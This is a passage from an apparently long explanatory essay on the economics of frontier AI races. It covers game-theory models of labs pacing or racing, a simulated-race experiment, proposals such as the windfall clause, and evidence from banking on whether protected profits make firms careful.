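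More generally, when firms see each other's decisions immediately, the frontier in this race ends up between the point where a monopolist would stop and the higher point where a firm would stop if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to stop. Today's frontier labs are probably closer to the firm with half the prize, since none of them is so far ahead that it has little left to gain.

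### Hidden progress and slow detection

Firms can keep up a pacing arrangement only if each would notice the other breaking it. Since labs can hide unreleased models, Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* in which a model becomes visible only after a deployment lag, L. It starts to earn profits and create risk at the same moment. A firm that secretly races while its rival keeps pace with safety builds a lead of

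L × (1 − g)

before the rival sees anything. With a six-month lag and safety rising at half speed, that is a lead of three months. The rival can respond by racing, but it can no longer close the gap, because the cheating firm is also at full speed.

A longer lag makes cheating more rewarding. Firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag if the risk is below the lower cutoff, and they can sustain it at every lag if the effective hazard is above the upper one. In between, they can sustain it only up to a maximum lag, as long as the risk never rises above the upper cutoff at any distance. With the invented numbers from earlier, the maximum is 20 months at a risk of 15% a year but only four months at a risk of 11%. Hidden progress undermines pacing most when firms see the danger as only just large enough to justify slowing down.

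Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a lab could shorten the lag by letting in an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the lab with access like an employee's. They give the evaluation group METR as an example. The benefit depends on rivals learning, at least in outline, what the evaluator sees, so an evaluator who reports only to the lab's management would not reassure them.

In *Racing to Ruin*, poor detection has even worse effects. If firms learn of a rival's decision to stop only after a long and uncertain delay, racing forever can be an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain to happen eventually. Neither firm gains by stopping alone, because the other would respond too late. With quicker detection, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium, but each firm would prefer to stop only after confirming that its rival has stopped.

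Better detection does not always help if firms also doubt that their rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that the rival is a type that never stops. When firms have little trust in their rival's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, they may stop at once or race forever, and somewhat faster detection can make matters worse because a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still.

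In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a first-mover advantage can lead firms to release AI too early, but a firm may instead wait to learn from its rival's release whether the technology is safe.

### An experiment with a simulated race

These models assume that firms calculate their interests correctly. Experiments can test whether people under competitive pressure behave as the theory predicts. One such experiment used a game from evolutionary game theory. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated a population of players who choose between safe and unsafe development and tend to copy whoever earns more. Unsafe players move s times as fast as safe players but may lose everything in a disaster.

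When the race is short and the final prize far outweighs the earnings along the way, unsafe play spreads if the probability of disaster is below 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development. But players would do better collectively by all playing safe if the probability is above 1 − 1/s. If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, individual and collective interests conflict when the probability is between 33% and 78%. More competitors widen this range. In long races, where the earnings along the way matter more than the final prize, safe play and strategies that start safe and then copy the rival usually win out.

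*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found that players acted unsafely less often when a few of them had many more connections than the rest.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this game for money. Their main analysis covers 338 people recruited online. Each person played a company competing with one other. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

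The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it. A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main questions, which were whether people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and whether a person's general taste for risk, measured with a separate choice of gambles, would predict unsafe play. The answer to both was no. Participants chose the unsafe option 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% of the time at 90%. The formula from Han and colleagues would have predicted a large difference, because its threshold of 78% falls between the two treatments. Unsafe play was also expensive.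 Two players who always played safe could expect to earn the equivalent of £1.18 each, while two who never did could expect about 54p at a maximum risk of 60% and 14p at 90%.

Unsafe play was higher, at 64.0%, in the treatment with a maximum risk of 10%. However, Fernández Domingos and Han added this treatment later and ran it on different dates with a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69% of this group, compared with 23% of the group with a maximum risk of 60%. The difference between treatments was no longer significant when the analysis controlled for nationality and other characteristics, so it is weak evidence that people respond to the level of risk.

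The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. The odds that a player would make an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. This result came from an exploratory analysis, and the effect was weaker in Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to play unsafe again. Averaged over all situations, players who were behind were no more likely to play unsafe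 than those who were ahead.

No treatment changed the size of a player's lead, either. Players got ahead largely by making unsafe choices, so leaders and followers differed in more than their position. An experiment that gave one player a head start at random would be a much better test of whether a lead makes people careful.

In this experiment, many people matched a rival's risky choices even when mutual caution would have paid better, which fits the concern that one lab's shortcuts will spread to others. A laboratory experiment can show that this mechanism is psychologically plausible, but not how strong it would be in a company. A frontier lab makes decisions over months, involving safety staff, lawyers, investors and regulators, with billions of dollars at stake instead of £2. The experiment also didn't test how people behave when most of the damage would fall on others, because a player's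 setback hurt only that player.

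## How a lasting prize sharpens the contest to win it

The players in that experiment competed for a fixed £2, whereas the size of the prize for frontier labs depends on how long the winner expects to stay ahead. A lasting lead may ease the pressure on a lab that already holds it, but until some lab does, the prospect of winning it gives every contender more reason to hurry. This is the main objection to the claim that durable leads improve safety.

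### Before and after the lead is settled

Suppose a lab is about to release a new kind of model, with a rival close behind. Being first earns $100 million a month more than being second. The lab will be first only if it skips testing, but then accidents, lawsuits and lost customers will cost it an expected $500 million. If the advantage of being first lasts 3 months, it is worth $300 million, so the lab tests. If the advantage lasts more than five months, it is worth more than $500 million, so the lab releases the model untested. At 60 months, the advantage is worth $6 billion.

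Testing would rarely guarantee that a lab loses first place. If testing lowered the chance of coming first by only 10 percentage points, the lab would test whenever the winner's advantage lasted less than 50 months, but it would still skip the test if the advantage lasted 60 months.

Once a lab has won, a durable lead encourages caution instead. If its rivals are too far behind to overtake it while it tests its next model, the lab gains little by skipping the test, and a serious failure could end its advantage early. With 60 months of that advantage left, a 10% chance of such a failure would put an expected $600 million of future profit at risk, on top of the original $500 million. With only 3 months left, the additional amount would be $30 million.

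Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, similarly limit their warning about competition to races in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage, several companies are competing, and no company's lead is entrenched yet. They add that being first may bring no advantage, because latecomers can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. Some studies of other industries find that these benefits often outweigh those of being first.

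The contest for technical leadership looks open in late 2026, with the best models only a few points apart. But a lab may have locked in its business customers for years while still competing to automate AI research. It could then be careful with the product but rush the research.

A government that makes leads more durable cannot easily make the eventual leader more cautious without also making labs rush beforehand, because labs will race for a protected position if they expect the winner to receive one.

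### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival to go first

Choi and colleagues model the release decision with two firms and two periods. Each firm has a technology that may be unsafe, and can either release it at once or spend the first period testing it privately. A release reveals whether the technology is safe, and the firm withdraws it after the first period if it is unsafe. Tests catch some unsafe technologies and never flag a safe one. The two firms' risks may be correlated, since AI companies build their models in similar ways. A firm that releases a safe technology first keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives, perhaps because it has collected user data or because customers find it hard to switch.

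In an invented example, a safe technology earns $100 million per period from the whole market, and an unsafe one costs its owner $100 million in liability. Each technology has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and tests are perfect. A monopolist would test first, because its expected profit is $45 million if it waits and $35 million if it releases at once. With two firms, whose risks have a correlation of 0.5, the choice depends on how much of the market the first to release keeps. The table shows one firm's expected profit over both periods.

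| Share the first firm keeps | Both test | Both release untested | It releases, rival tests | It tests, rival releases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $29m | $24m | $22m | $25m | Both test |
| 75% | $29m | $24m | $27m | $21m | Both test or both release |
| 90% | $29m | $24m | $32m | $16m | Both release untested |

At 90%, the firms are in a race to the bottom, because each does better by releasing without testing no matter what its rival does, although both would earn more if both tested. At 75%, a firm tests if it expects its rival to test and releases without testing if it expects its rival to do that. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome in this case, where both release without testing, a race driven by fear of missing out. A rival's release makes an untested release more urgent and also reduces the firm's expected loss in the first period, because two firms that share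 the market also share that loss.

Firms race more readily when their technologies are similar, because a first-mover advantage is worth having only if the rival also turns out to have a safe product, and similarity makes that more likely. In the example, releasing at once is a firm's best choice regardless of what its rival does if the first mover keeps more than 81% of the market. That threshold falls to 72% if the two technologies are always safe or unsafe together, and rises to 99% if their risks are independent. The 81% threshold also falls, to 65%, if the advantage lasts twice as long, which makes the second period count for twice as much.

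Poor tests can have the opposite effect. Suppose the technologies are either both safe or both unsafe, and tests catch only 75% of unsafe ones. A firm then learns more from a rival's release than from its own tests, so each wants the other to go first. If the chance of an unsafe technology is 62% and the first firm keeps 60% of the market, a lone pioneer loses about $1 million on average, while the firm that watches gains $15 million. Their combined $14 million is more than the $11 million they would earn if both waited, but neither wants to be the pioneer, so both wait.

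Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, meaning less entry than would maximise the firms' joint profit. But when the possible harm to society is large enough and both periods count equally, welfare is highest if neither firm releases in the first period, so free-riding on a rival's experiment would protect the public.

The risk determines which distortion can occur. The ranges below assume that liability equals one period's profit, that both periods count equally, and that the first firm keeps 75% of the market.

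| Chance that a technology is unsafe | Possible distortion |
|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | Race to the bottom |
| 60% to about 73% | Insufficient entry |
| Above about 73% | None, because neither firm would release untested even without competition |

When the risk is below 50%, releasing at once is profitable, and even cooperating firms would do so. A stronger first-mover advantage extends the race to higher risks, but never beyond 67%. These ranges assume that firms settle on the more profitable outcome whenever two are possible. Without that assumption, fear of missing out can cause a race in part of the second range as well.

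The percentages are high because the firm's liability is so low. If liability were ten times as large, releasing an untested product for one period would stop being profitable at a risk of 9% instead of 50%. The assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe technology is more troubling, since nobody can recall a stolen model. Choi and colleagues recommend weakening first-mover advantages, for instance through public support for open models, which is the opposite of protecting a leader's advantage.

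### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Labs would have some reason to hurry even without a prize for finishing first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, estimates how much the prize adds to that pressure in one scenario. Three evenly matched labs go through a takeoff period, which begins with a model that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so slower development leaves researchers better prepared for each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If they avoid one, the winner gets half of the industry's final value. A head start improves a lab's odds but doesn't guarantee a win. A lab one year ahead of two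 evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time.

One more month of delay reduces a racing lab's expected payoff by 2.75%, with 0.25 points from discounting and 2.5 from the lower chance of winning. The lab will accept the delay only if it improves the chance of survival by at least as much. Each of the three labs causes only a third of the danger, so one lab's delay improves survival by that much only if the same delay by all three would improve it by about 8.3%. This hurdle for slowing down consists of 0.25 points for discounting, 0.5 for the hazard externality (the danger that each lab's speed imposes on the others) and 7.5 for the contest. Under a common rule, the labs keep their relative positions and take all of the danger into account, so the hurdle is only 0.25%.

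| What drives the labs | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, externality and contest (racing) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Discounting and contest | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Discounting and externality | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Discounting only (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91% of the gap. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's share of the gap therefore averages 65% over the two orders. The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much danger for any gain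 from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

The contest matters less if the technology is less dangerous. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second, for an average of 44%.

A longer-lasting lead would presumably give the winner a larger share of the industry's final value, and a larger share increases the risk from racing. The risk is 75% if the winner receives half. It falls to 49% if the winner receives a quarter and a head start is still as useful. If the winner receives three quarters, labs spend everything they have not set aside for safety on capability research, and the risk rises to 81%.

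All these numbers describe an illustrative scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to devote half their computing power to research. This made the contest account for whatever speed the other forces could not explain, so its 7.5 points of the hurdle are not independent evidence that labs are racing for a prize.

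For some inputs, no contest strength makes labs choose 50%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and the externality alone push labs past that level. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe are only 5% to 10%, although estimates that assumed full-speed development would probably be higher. The fit also fails if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, because rushing then reduces the time exposed to danger. The prize still matters, however. With the contest at its original strength and a takeoff of 9 or 12 months, labs race as fast as the model allows.

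The model also leaves out revenue during the takeoff, holds safety spending fixed and gives no lab a head start. It therefore describes the period before any lab has secured the lead, and cannot show how a lab would behave once it had.

### If every lab published its findings

If private leads cause much of the hurry, abolishing them should slow the labs down. Gan considers an extreme form of open source, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All the labs then work from a shared frontier, so none can get ahead and the contest disappears.

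The hazard externality also disappears. Each lab's research now speeds up the whole industry, so the lab weighs the effect on everyone's danger against the effect on everyone's arrival date, as someone setting a common rule for all labs would. Research falls to the same 0.06% of computing power. Publishing only how much computing power a lab spends on safety would not have this effect, because the lab's discoveries would stay private.

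Real releases would fall well short of this ideal. At the baseline contest strength, a six-month publication lag that gave a lab a six-month head start would still improve its odds against a rival by 57%. Labs could also withhold their most valuable research, and foreign rivals could use whatever the labs published.

The model also assumes that the industry is worth the same when every lab has the same technology. Commoditization would probably lower profits, which would make racing less attractive but also leave less money for safety work. The model covers only accidents and loss of control, so it omits the risk that published capabilities could reach people who want to misuse them.

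### Giving part of the prize away

Another remedy lets the leader keep its lead but reduces the reward. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI firms promise to donate a large part of any extreme profits, and that they make this promise before any of them has a serious prospect of earning such profits. The main aim is to spread the benefits of AI, but a smaller prize could also weaken firms' incentive to race.

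Bova and colleagues add the clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, the extra value of beating a rival. Donations reduce enmity because the losers benefit from them too. Suppose that the lead is 0.2, enmity is 1, and every firm values a donated dollar at 60 cents. A pledge of half the prize raises the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.32, and a pledge of 87% makes the leader completely safe. The larger pledge also raises the leader's expected payoff from 20% to 65% of the value of a safe win, because the leader does better by winning safely and donating most of the prize than by risking a likely disaster to keep all of it.

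The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. The more dangerous the race, the more firms gain from signing. If firms know who leads and the leader is not yet completely safe, some version of the clause always benefits them all, as long as they value a donated dollar at 50 cents or more. A leader so far ahead that it would be completely safe anyway only loses by signing. The best time to agree on a clause is therefore before any firm is that far ahead.

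The pledges that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest are much smaller. A firm would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. The first threshold is now roughly $120 billion a year, so the clause would not affect the release decision at the start of this section, which involved $1.2 billion a year. In their example, a firm that earns $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion gives away $488 billion, or about 10% of its profit. In the race above, a 10% pledge raises the leader's safety level only from 0.20 to 0.21.

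The clause might even intensify the race. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that a winning firm's managers would in practice decide where the donations went. In an example from the discussion below the post, a chief executive owns 10% of a company that must give away half of its profits. The executive's share falls from 10% to 5% of profits, but the executive gains control of the 50% that goes to charity. Someone with strong political aims might prefer that. The calculation by Bova and colleagues assumes that winners and losers value the donations equally, which would be unlikely if the winner chose the causes. The post proposes that firms agree on the same beneficiaries in advance.

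Enforcement is another weakness. In *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause* (2022), the AI safety researcher points out that a firm with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for one year. O'Keefe replies that a few large beneficiaries could afford to fight back, especially if the contract made the firm pay their legal costs.

According to *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an English court that thought a future windfall too speculative would award only small damages for a breach of the clause. Just before the profits arrived, a firm could also sell its technology to a buyer that had not signed the clause. If breaking the promise to share profits is cheaper than keeping it, the promise gives rivals little reason to slow down.

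Investors may also avoid firms that sign a windfall clause, an objection that *The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms* discusses. One proposed answer is to pay the beneficiaries in shares that rank below those of new investors. A clause that takes effect only once every competitor has signed also removes the disadvantage, but it lets any one firm block the clause by refusing to sign.

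OpenAI once limited the prize for its own investors by capping their returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest of them. In May 2025 it announced a plan to remove the cap, Fortune (2025) reported. The company said the cap had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did with many strong competitors, as quoted in Advisor Perspectives (2025). It completed its restructuring that October, according to Fortune (2025). In the race models, a promise to share the prize helps most when there are several close competitors, which is when OpenAI gave its promise up. But a promise that binds only one lab does little to make the others race less hard, and it can make raising money harder for that lab when rivals offer unlimited returns.

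## Future profits as a reason for caution: the evidence from banking

Giving away part of the prize leaves the winner with less to lose, which is a drawback because a firm that expects large profits for many years has a selfish reason to avoid any gamble that could put it out of business. The value of those future profits is called franchise value. Economists have studied its effect on risk-taking most closely in banking, because governments protected banks from competition for decades and then removed much of the protection.

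### Why a valuable licence can make a bank careful

A bank invests mostly other people's money. If a risky loan pays off, the owners keep the profit, but if it fails badly enough to sink the bank, depositors bear much of the loss. Deposit insurance protects depositors, but it removes their reason to leave a reckless bank or demand higher interest from it. If the insurer charges every bank the same rate, as the American system did in the 1980s, a bank that takes more risk pays no more for its insurance.

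Marcus (1984), in *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, pointed out that the argument for insured banks to gamble as much as regulators allow leaves out the bank's charter, its government licence to operate. A charter is valuable when few competitors can get one, and an insolvent bank may lose it. In Marcus's analysis, this possible loss can make a bank extremely cautious, but risk-taking becomes more likely to pay as the charter loses value. Marcus therefore warned that deregulation could cause more insolvencies by letting in new competitors, unless governments offset the effect.

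The same idea may explain why American deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years and then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. Insured banks had been able to gamble all along, but Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that growing competition had made their charters less valuable. In his account, banks then made riskier investments and held less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first.

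To test this, Keeley used data on 85 large bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1970 to 1986. He measured market power by dividing the market value of a bank's assets by their value in its accounts. If investors value assets of $100 million at $105 million, the extra $5 million reflects profits that they don't expect competition to take away. Banks with a higher ratio held more capital and paid lower interest on large, uninsured deposits, so the depositors, who could lose their money, evidently considered these banks safer. But investors may also pay more for a bank because it has good managers, who may be careful for other reasons, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that protection from competition made the banks cautious.

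### The condition for caution

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, turned the argument into a condition that a bank can check each year. Their bank chooses between a prudent investment and a gamble. The gamble has a lower average return once everyone's losses are counted, but it pays the owners more if it succeeds. At the end of the year, a regulator inspects the accounts and closes any bank that cannot repay its depositors. The bank stays prudent if

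extra profit expected from gambling this year ≤ chance of failure × value of future profits

Suppose a safe year earns a bank 10, while a gamble earns it 24 with probability 0.7 and otherwise closes it. V is the value, at the end of the year, of all the profits that would follow. Playing safe is worth 10 + V, and gambling is worth 0.7 × (24 + V), or 16.8 + 0.7V. Playing safe is therefore at least as good for the bank only if 0.3V is at least 6.8, so V must be about 22.7 or more. A bank with a lower V will gamble even if a failure also costs depositors or their insurer 30, in which case the gamble produces only 7.8 on average for everyone together (16.8 minus 30% of 30), less than the 10 from a safe year.

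V depends heavily on how long the bank expects its profits to last. If it earns 10 a year indefinitely and discounts future profits at 10% a year, V is 100 and the gamble is a bad idea. If there is also a 20% chance each year that competitors will take all its business, V falls to about 27, which is just enough to deter the gamble. At 30%, V is 17.5 and the bank gambles.

Competition also makes the gamble itself more tempting. Suppose the bank's business is completely secure, but it has to pay depositors an extra 8 a year in interest to keep them. A safe year now earns 2 and a successful gamble earns 16. If the gamble fails, the bank closes and doesn't pay the extra interest. The expected extra profit from gambling therefore rises from 6.8 to 9.2, so V must be at least 30.7 for the bank to play safe, but at a profit of 2 a year V is only 20.

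Regulators usually respond to this problem by requiring banks to hold more capital, so that the owners lose more when a gamble fails. But capital is expensive, so the requirement also reduces profits in every future year. Hellmann and colleagues show that for banks that care enough about the future, the reduction in future profits outweighs the owners' greater exposure to losses, and a higher requirement makes gambling more attractive. They recommend adding a ceiling on the interest banks can pay depositors, which raises future profits by limiting competition.

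When such ceilings kept American banks from competing freely on interest rates in the 1960s and 1970s, the banks competed through advertising, new branches and gifts such as toasters. This spending used up part of the profit that the ceilings were protecting. If a government protects firms' margins to make them careful, the firms may likewise spend the protected money on competing in other ways.

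### How market power can make banks riskier

According to *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (De Nicolo and Boyd, 2003), the franchise-value argument made regulators and central bankers less favourable to competition and led them to encourage mergers when banks were unstable. The paper argues that the theory behind this policy is fragile because it leaves out how market power affects borrowers.

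*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) objects that a bank with few competitors can charge more interest on loans, and a borrower who owes more has a stronger reason to gamble. In an invented example, a borrower needs $100 and can choose between a project that always returns $120 and one that returns $130 half the time and nothing otherwise. At 5% interest, the borrower keeps $15 from the safe project and an average of $12.50 from the risky one, so the borrower chooses the safe one. At 15%, the amounts are $5 and $7.50, so the borrower chooses the risky one. Higher interest rates can therefore make a bank's loans riskier even if the bank never decided to take more risk.

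Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) combined the two arguments and found that the relation between competition and risk can be U-shaped. Lower loan rates make borrowers safer, but they also reduce the interest a bank collects from borrowers who repay, which helps cover its losses on those who don't. Suppose a bank has no capital, pays depositors 2% and recovers nothing from borrowers who default. The expected default rates in the table are invented.

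| Interest rate on loans | Default rate the bank can survive | Expected default rate | Room for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (little competition) | 8.9% | 8.0% | 0.9 points |
| 8% (moderate competition) | 5.6% | 3.0% | 2.6 points |
| 4% (intense competition) | 1.9% | 1.5% | 0.4 points |

The bank is safest when competition is moderate. Starting from a near-monopoly, more competition makes it safer because its borrowers take fewer risks. Past a certain point, more competition makes it less safe because the thinner margin outweighs that benefit.

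### What happened when competition changed

Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007), in *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*, tested the theory on about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries between 1993 and 2004. In both samples, banks in more concentrated markets made higher profits but were more likely to fail. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the franchise-value argument, that higher profits make banks safer.

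But concentration, the share of the market that the largest banks hold, is a poor measure of competition. A market with two banks can be very competitive if a third could easily enter. Concentration can also be a result of bank failures rather than a cause, since failures leave fewer banks. Researchers have therefore looked for changes in competition that were unrelated to how risky the banks already were.

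Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, studied the removal of barriers to banking across American state lines. For most of the twentieth century, states kept out banks from other states. In the 1980s they began to admit them, at different times and often through agreements with particular states. When California opened to banks from Arizona, for example, banks in southern California faced more new competition than those farther north. Jiang and colleagues could therefore compare banks in the same state and year by their distance from the new competitors.

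The sample covers 446 bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995. Moving a bank from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition made its share price about 50% more volatile and increased its average loss on its worst trading days by about the same proportion. Competition also lowered profits and charter values, as the franchise-value argument predicts. But it also led banks to do more business outside traditional lending and to lend more to new customers, about whom they knew less, and these changes could explain part of the extra risk.

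Jayaratne and Strahan (1998) found that the same deregulation reduced bad loans. But they compared whole states, and Jiang and colleagues object that some other feature of a state could have influenced both when it deregulated and how risky its banks were.

Late nineteenth-century banking allows a cleaner comparison. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) studies a period when the founders of a national bank needed twice as much capital in a town of just over 6,000 people as in an otherwise similar town of just under 6,000. When a census showed that a town had crossed this threshold, the higher requirement applied only to new banks, so existing banks gained protection from competition without changing anything themselves.

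In an earlier draft, Carlson and colleagues report that towns just above the line gained about 0.25 to 0.3 fewer new national banks over the following decade, a large difference when most of these towns had only one or two. The protected banks held more capital relative to their assets, and their failure rate over the decade was about 5 percentage points lower. That difference is larger than the overall failure rate of 4%, so its exact size should be treated with some caution. But loans grew 13 to 15 points less, and farm output per person was lower ten years later.

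The existing banks behaved differently even in towns where the number of banks stayed the same for the whole decade. Their lending slowed soon after the census, before any new bank could have opened. They were apparently responding to how easily a competitor could enter. If AI labs respond in the same way, how long they expect their profits to last could affect their caution more than how many rivals they currently have.

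Across the literature, the average effect of competition is close to zero. Havránek and Žigraiová (2015), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little connection between competition and stability. Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2019), in *Another Look at "Bank Competition and Financial Stability"*, repeated the analysis and added 35 studies, for a total of 1,360 estimates. They converted each estimate to a partial correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive number means more competition goes with more stability. The average was −0.001, or −0.009 if each study counts equally. Economists usually consider a partial correlation small if its absolute value is below 0.07.

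An average near zero could mean that competition has little effect on bank risk, or that it makes banks riskier in some markets and safer in others, as Martinez-Miera and Repullo's theory allows. The average also combines studies that isolate a change in competition with many that only compare more and less concentrated markets. Jiang and colleagues and Carlson and colleagues provide better evidence that losing protected profits can make a firm reckless, but both groups studied American banks, and the effect may not be as strong elsewhere.

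### From banks to AI labs

These studies are all about banks, so applying them to AI labs is an inference. A lab might gamble by releasing a model without finishing its tests. Its franchise value depends on its expected margins and how long they will last, not directly on its technical lead. A lab that loses money today may still have a high franchise value if it expects to survive long enough to earn profits later.

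If commoditization slowly reduces those profits, a lab's behaviour could change suddenly. In the worked example, a firm with a V of 23 plays safe and one with a V of 22 gambles. A real lab makes many decisions of different sizes, so the change would probably be more gradual. Even so, years of careful behaviour would be weak evidence of how the lab would act once its margins had collapsed.

The borrower argument has only a loose parallel in AI. A lab with market power does not lend to its customers, so its high prices do not give them the same reason to take risks. High prices could, however, push customers towards cheaper open-weight models, which they can run without the lab's safeguards. Any resulting harm would not appear in the lab's own safety record.

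The argument depends on somebody else bearing part of the loss, not on deposit insurance, which AI labs lack. Hellmann and colleagues report that their main results also hold without such insurance, and the nineteenth-century banks took more risk under competition although they had no deposit insurance, central bank or prospect of a bailout. Part of the loss from an AI lab's risks would fall on outsiders, who cannot charge the lab more for taking those risks, as a worried lender would. If the damage exceeds what the lab is worth, its owners are usually not liable for the rest.

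V does not include this harm. Suppose V is 20 and a failed gamble would do 100 of damage to outsiders, none of which the lab has to pay for. Gambling is worth 30.8 to the lab and playing safe is worth 30, so the lab gambles, gaining 0.8 while imposing an expected loss of 30 on others. Raising V above 22.7 would prevent this gamble, but the lab would still accept any gamble that was good for its owners, however much damage it could do to others.

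A government might also rescue a lab that it relied on for defence or public services. Banks have long benefited from the expectation of a rescue, even in countries without formal deposit insurance, because governments tend to step in during a crisis. A lab that expects a rescue has less to lose from failure, and a government would probably be most reluctant to let the labs with the strongest market positions fail.

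The banking model is least applicable when one firm's failure can destroy the others. When a bank fails, its surviving competitors may lose depositors who panic, but they may also gain the failed bank's customers. A catastrophe caused by one AI lab could wipe out every lab's future profits, which is the shared hazard in the race models. Suppose V is 30, so that a lab with no dangerous rivals would choose the safe option. If there is a 30% chance that a rival will cause such a catastrophe, the lab's own caution protects only 0.3 × 0.7 × 30 = 6.3 of future profit. Gambling would gain it 6.8, so gambling is again the more profitable choice.

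If the rival is a similar lab considering the same gamble, each lab will do what it expects the other to do, whether that is gambling or playing safe. If a rival has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, V must be at least 32.4 to keep a lab careful. If three independent rivals each have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, V must be about 44. A durable market position therefore encourages caution most in a lab whose rivals are also careful, or too far behind to do much damage.

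A successful gamble may also be worth more to a lab than to a bank. The bank gets one year of extra profit, while a lab that skips its tests and wins an important race might get many. If success adds 10 to the lab's future profits, the expected gain from gambling rises from 6.8 to 13.8. V would then have to be at least 46 for the lab not to gamble, even with no threat from rivals.

Finally, the threat of losing future profits encourages caution only if failure leads to that loss. In the model by Hellmann and colleagues, the regulator sees every failed gamble and always closes the bank. Real supervisors have sometimes let insolvent banks stay open, which gives those banks a strong reason to gamble again because only a lucky win can save them. Failure at an AI lab is harder to define, let alone detect. A lab may release a dangerous model that causes no visible harm for months, or have a serious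 internal accident that outsiders never hear about, and it may keep its customers in either case.

Suppose a failed gamble closes the lab only half the time, and otherwise costs it just that year's profit. The chance of losing V then falls from 30% to 15%, and V has to be about 45 instead of 22.7 to make the lab careful. Examiners inside the lab, like bank supervisors, could notice failures that outsiders miss. But the lab still keeps its future profits after a failed gamble unless customers, courts or a regulator act on what the examiners find.

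## Monopoly profits as a source of money for long-term research

Secure profits give a firm both something to lose and money to spend. Some economists and technologists credit monopolies with much of the major industrial research of the twentieth century, because a firm without serious rivals can wait for results and keep most of the gains. If this holds for AI, a lab well protected from competitors could pay for safety research that takes years to become useful, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

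Suppose a project costs $100 million now and will be worth $1 billion to its industry in 15 years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that gain is worth $239 million today. A secure monopolist would capture all of it, so it would fund the project. One of ten equal competitors would capture a tenth, or $24 million, so it would not. A monopolist with a 20% chance each year of losing its market wouldn't fund the project either, because it has only a 3.5% chance of still holding the market in 15 years, which reduces the project's value to about $8 million. A company therefore has a financial reason to fund such a project only if its market share is both large and likely to last.

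### Bell Labs

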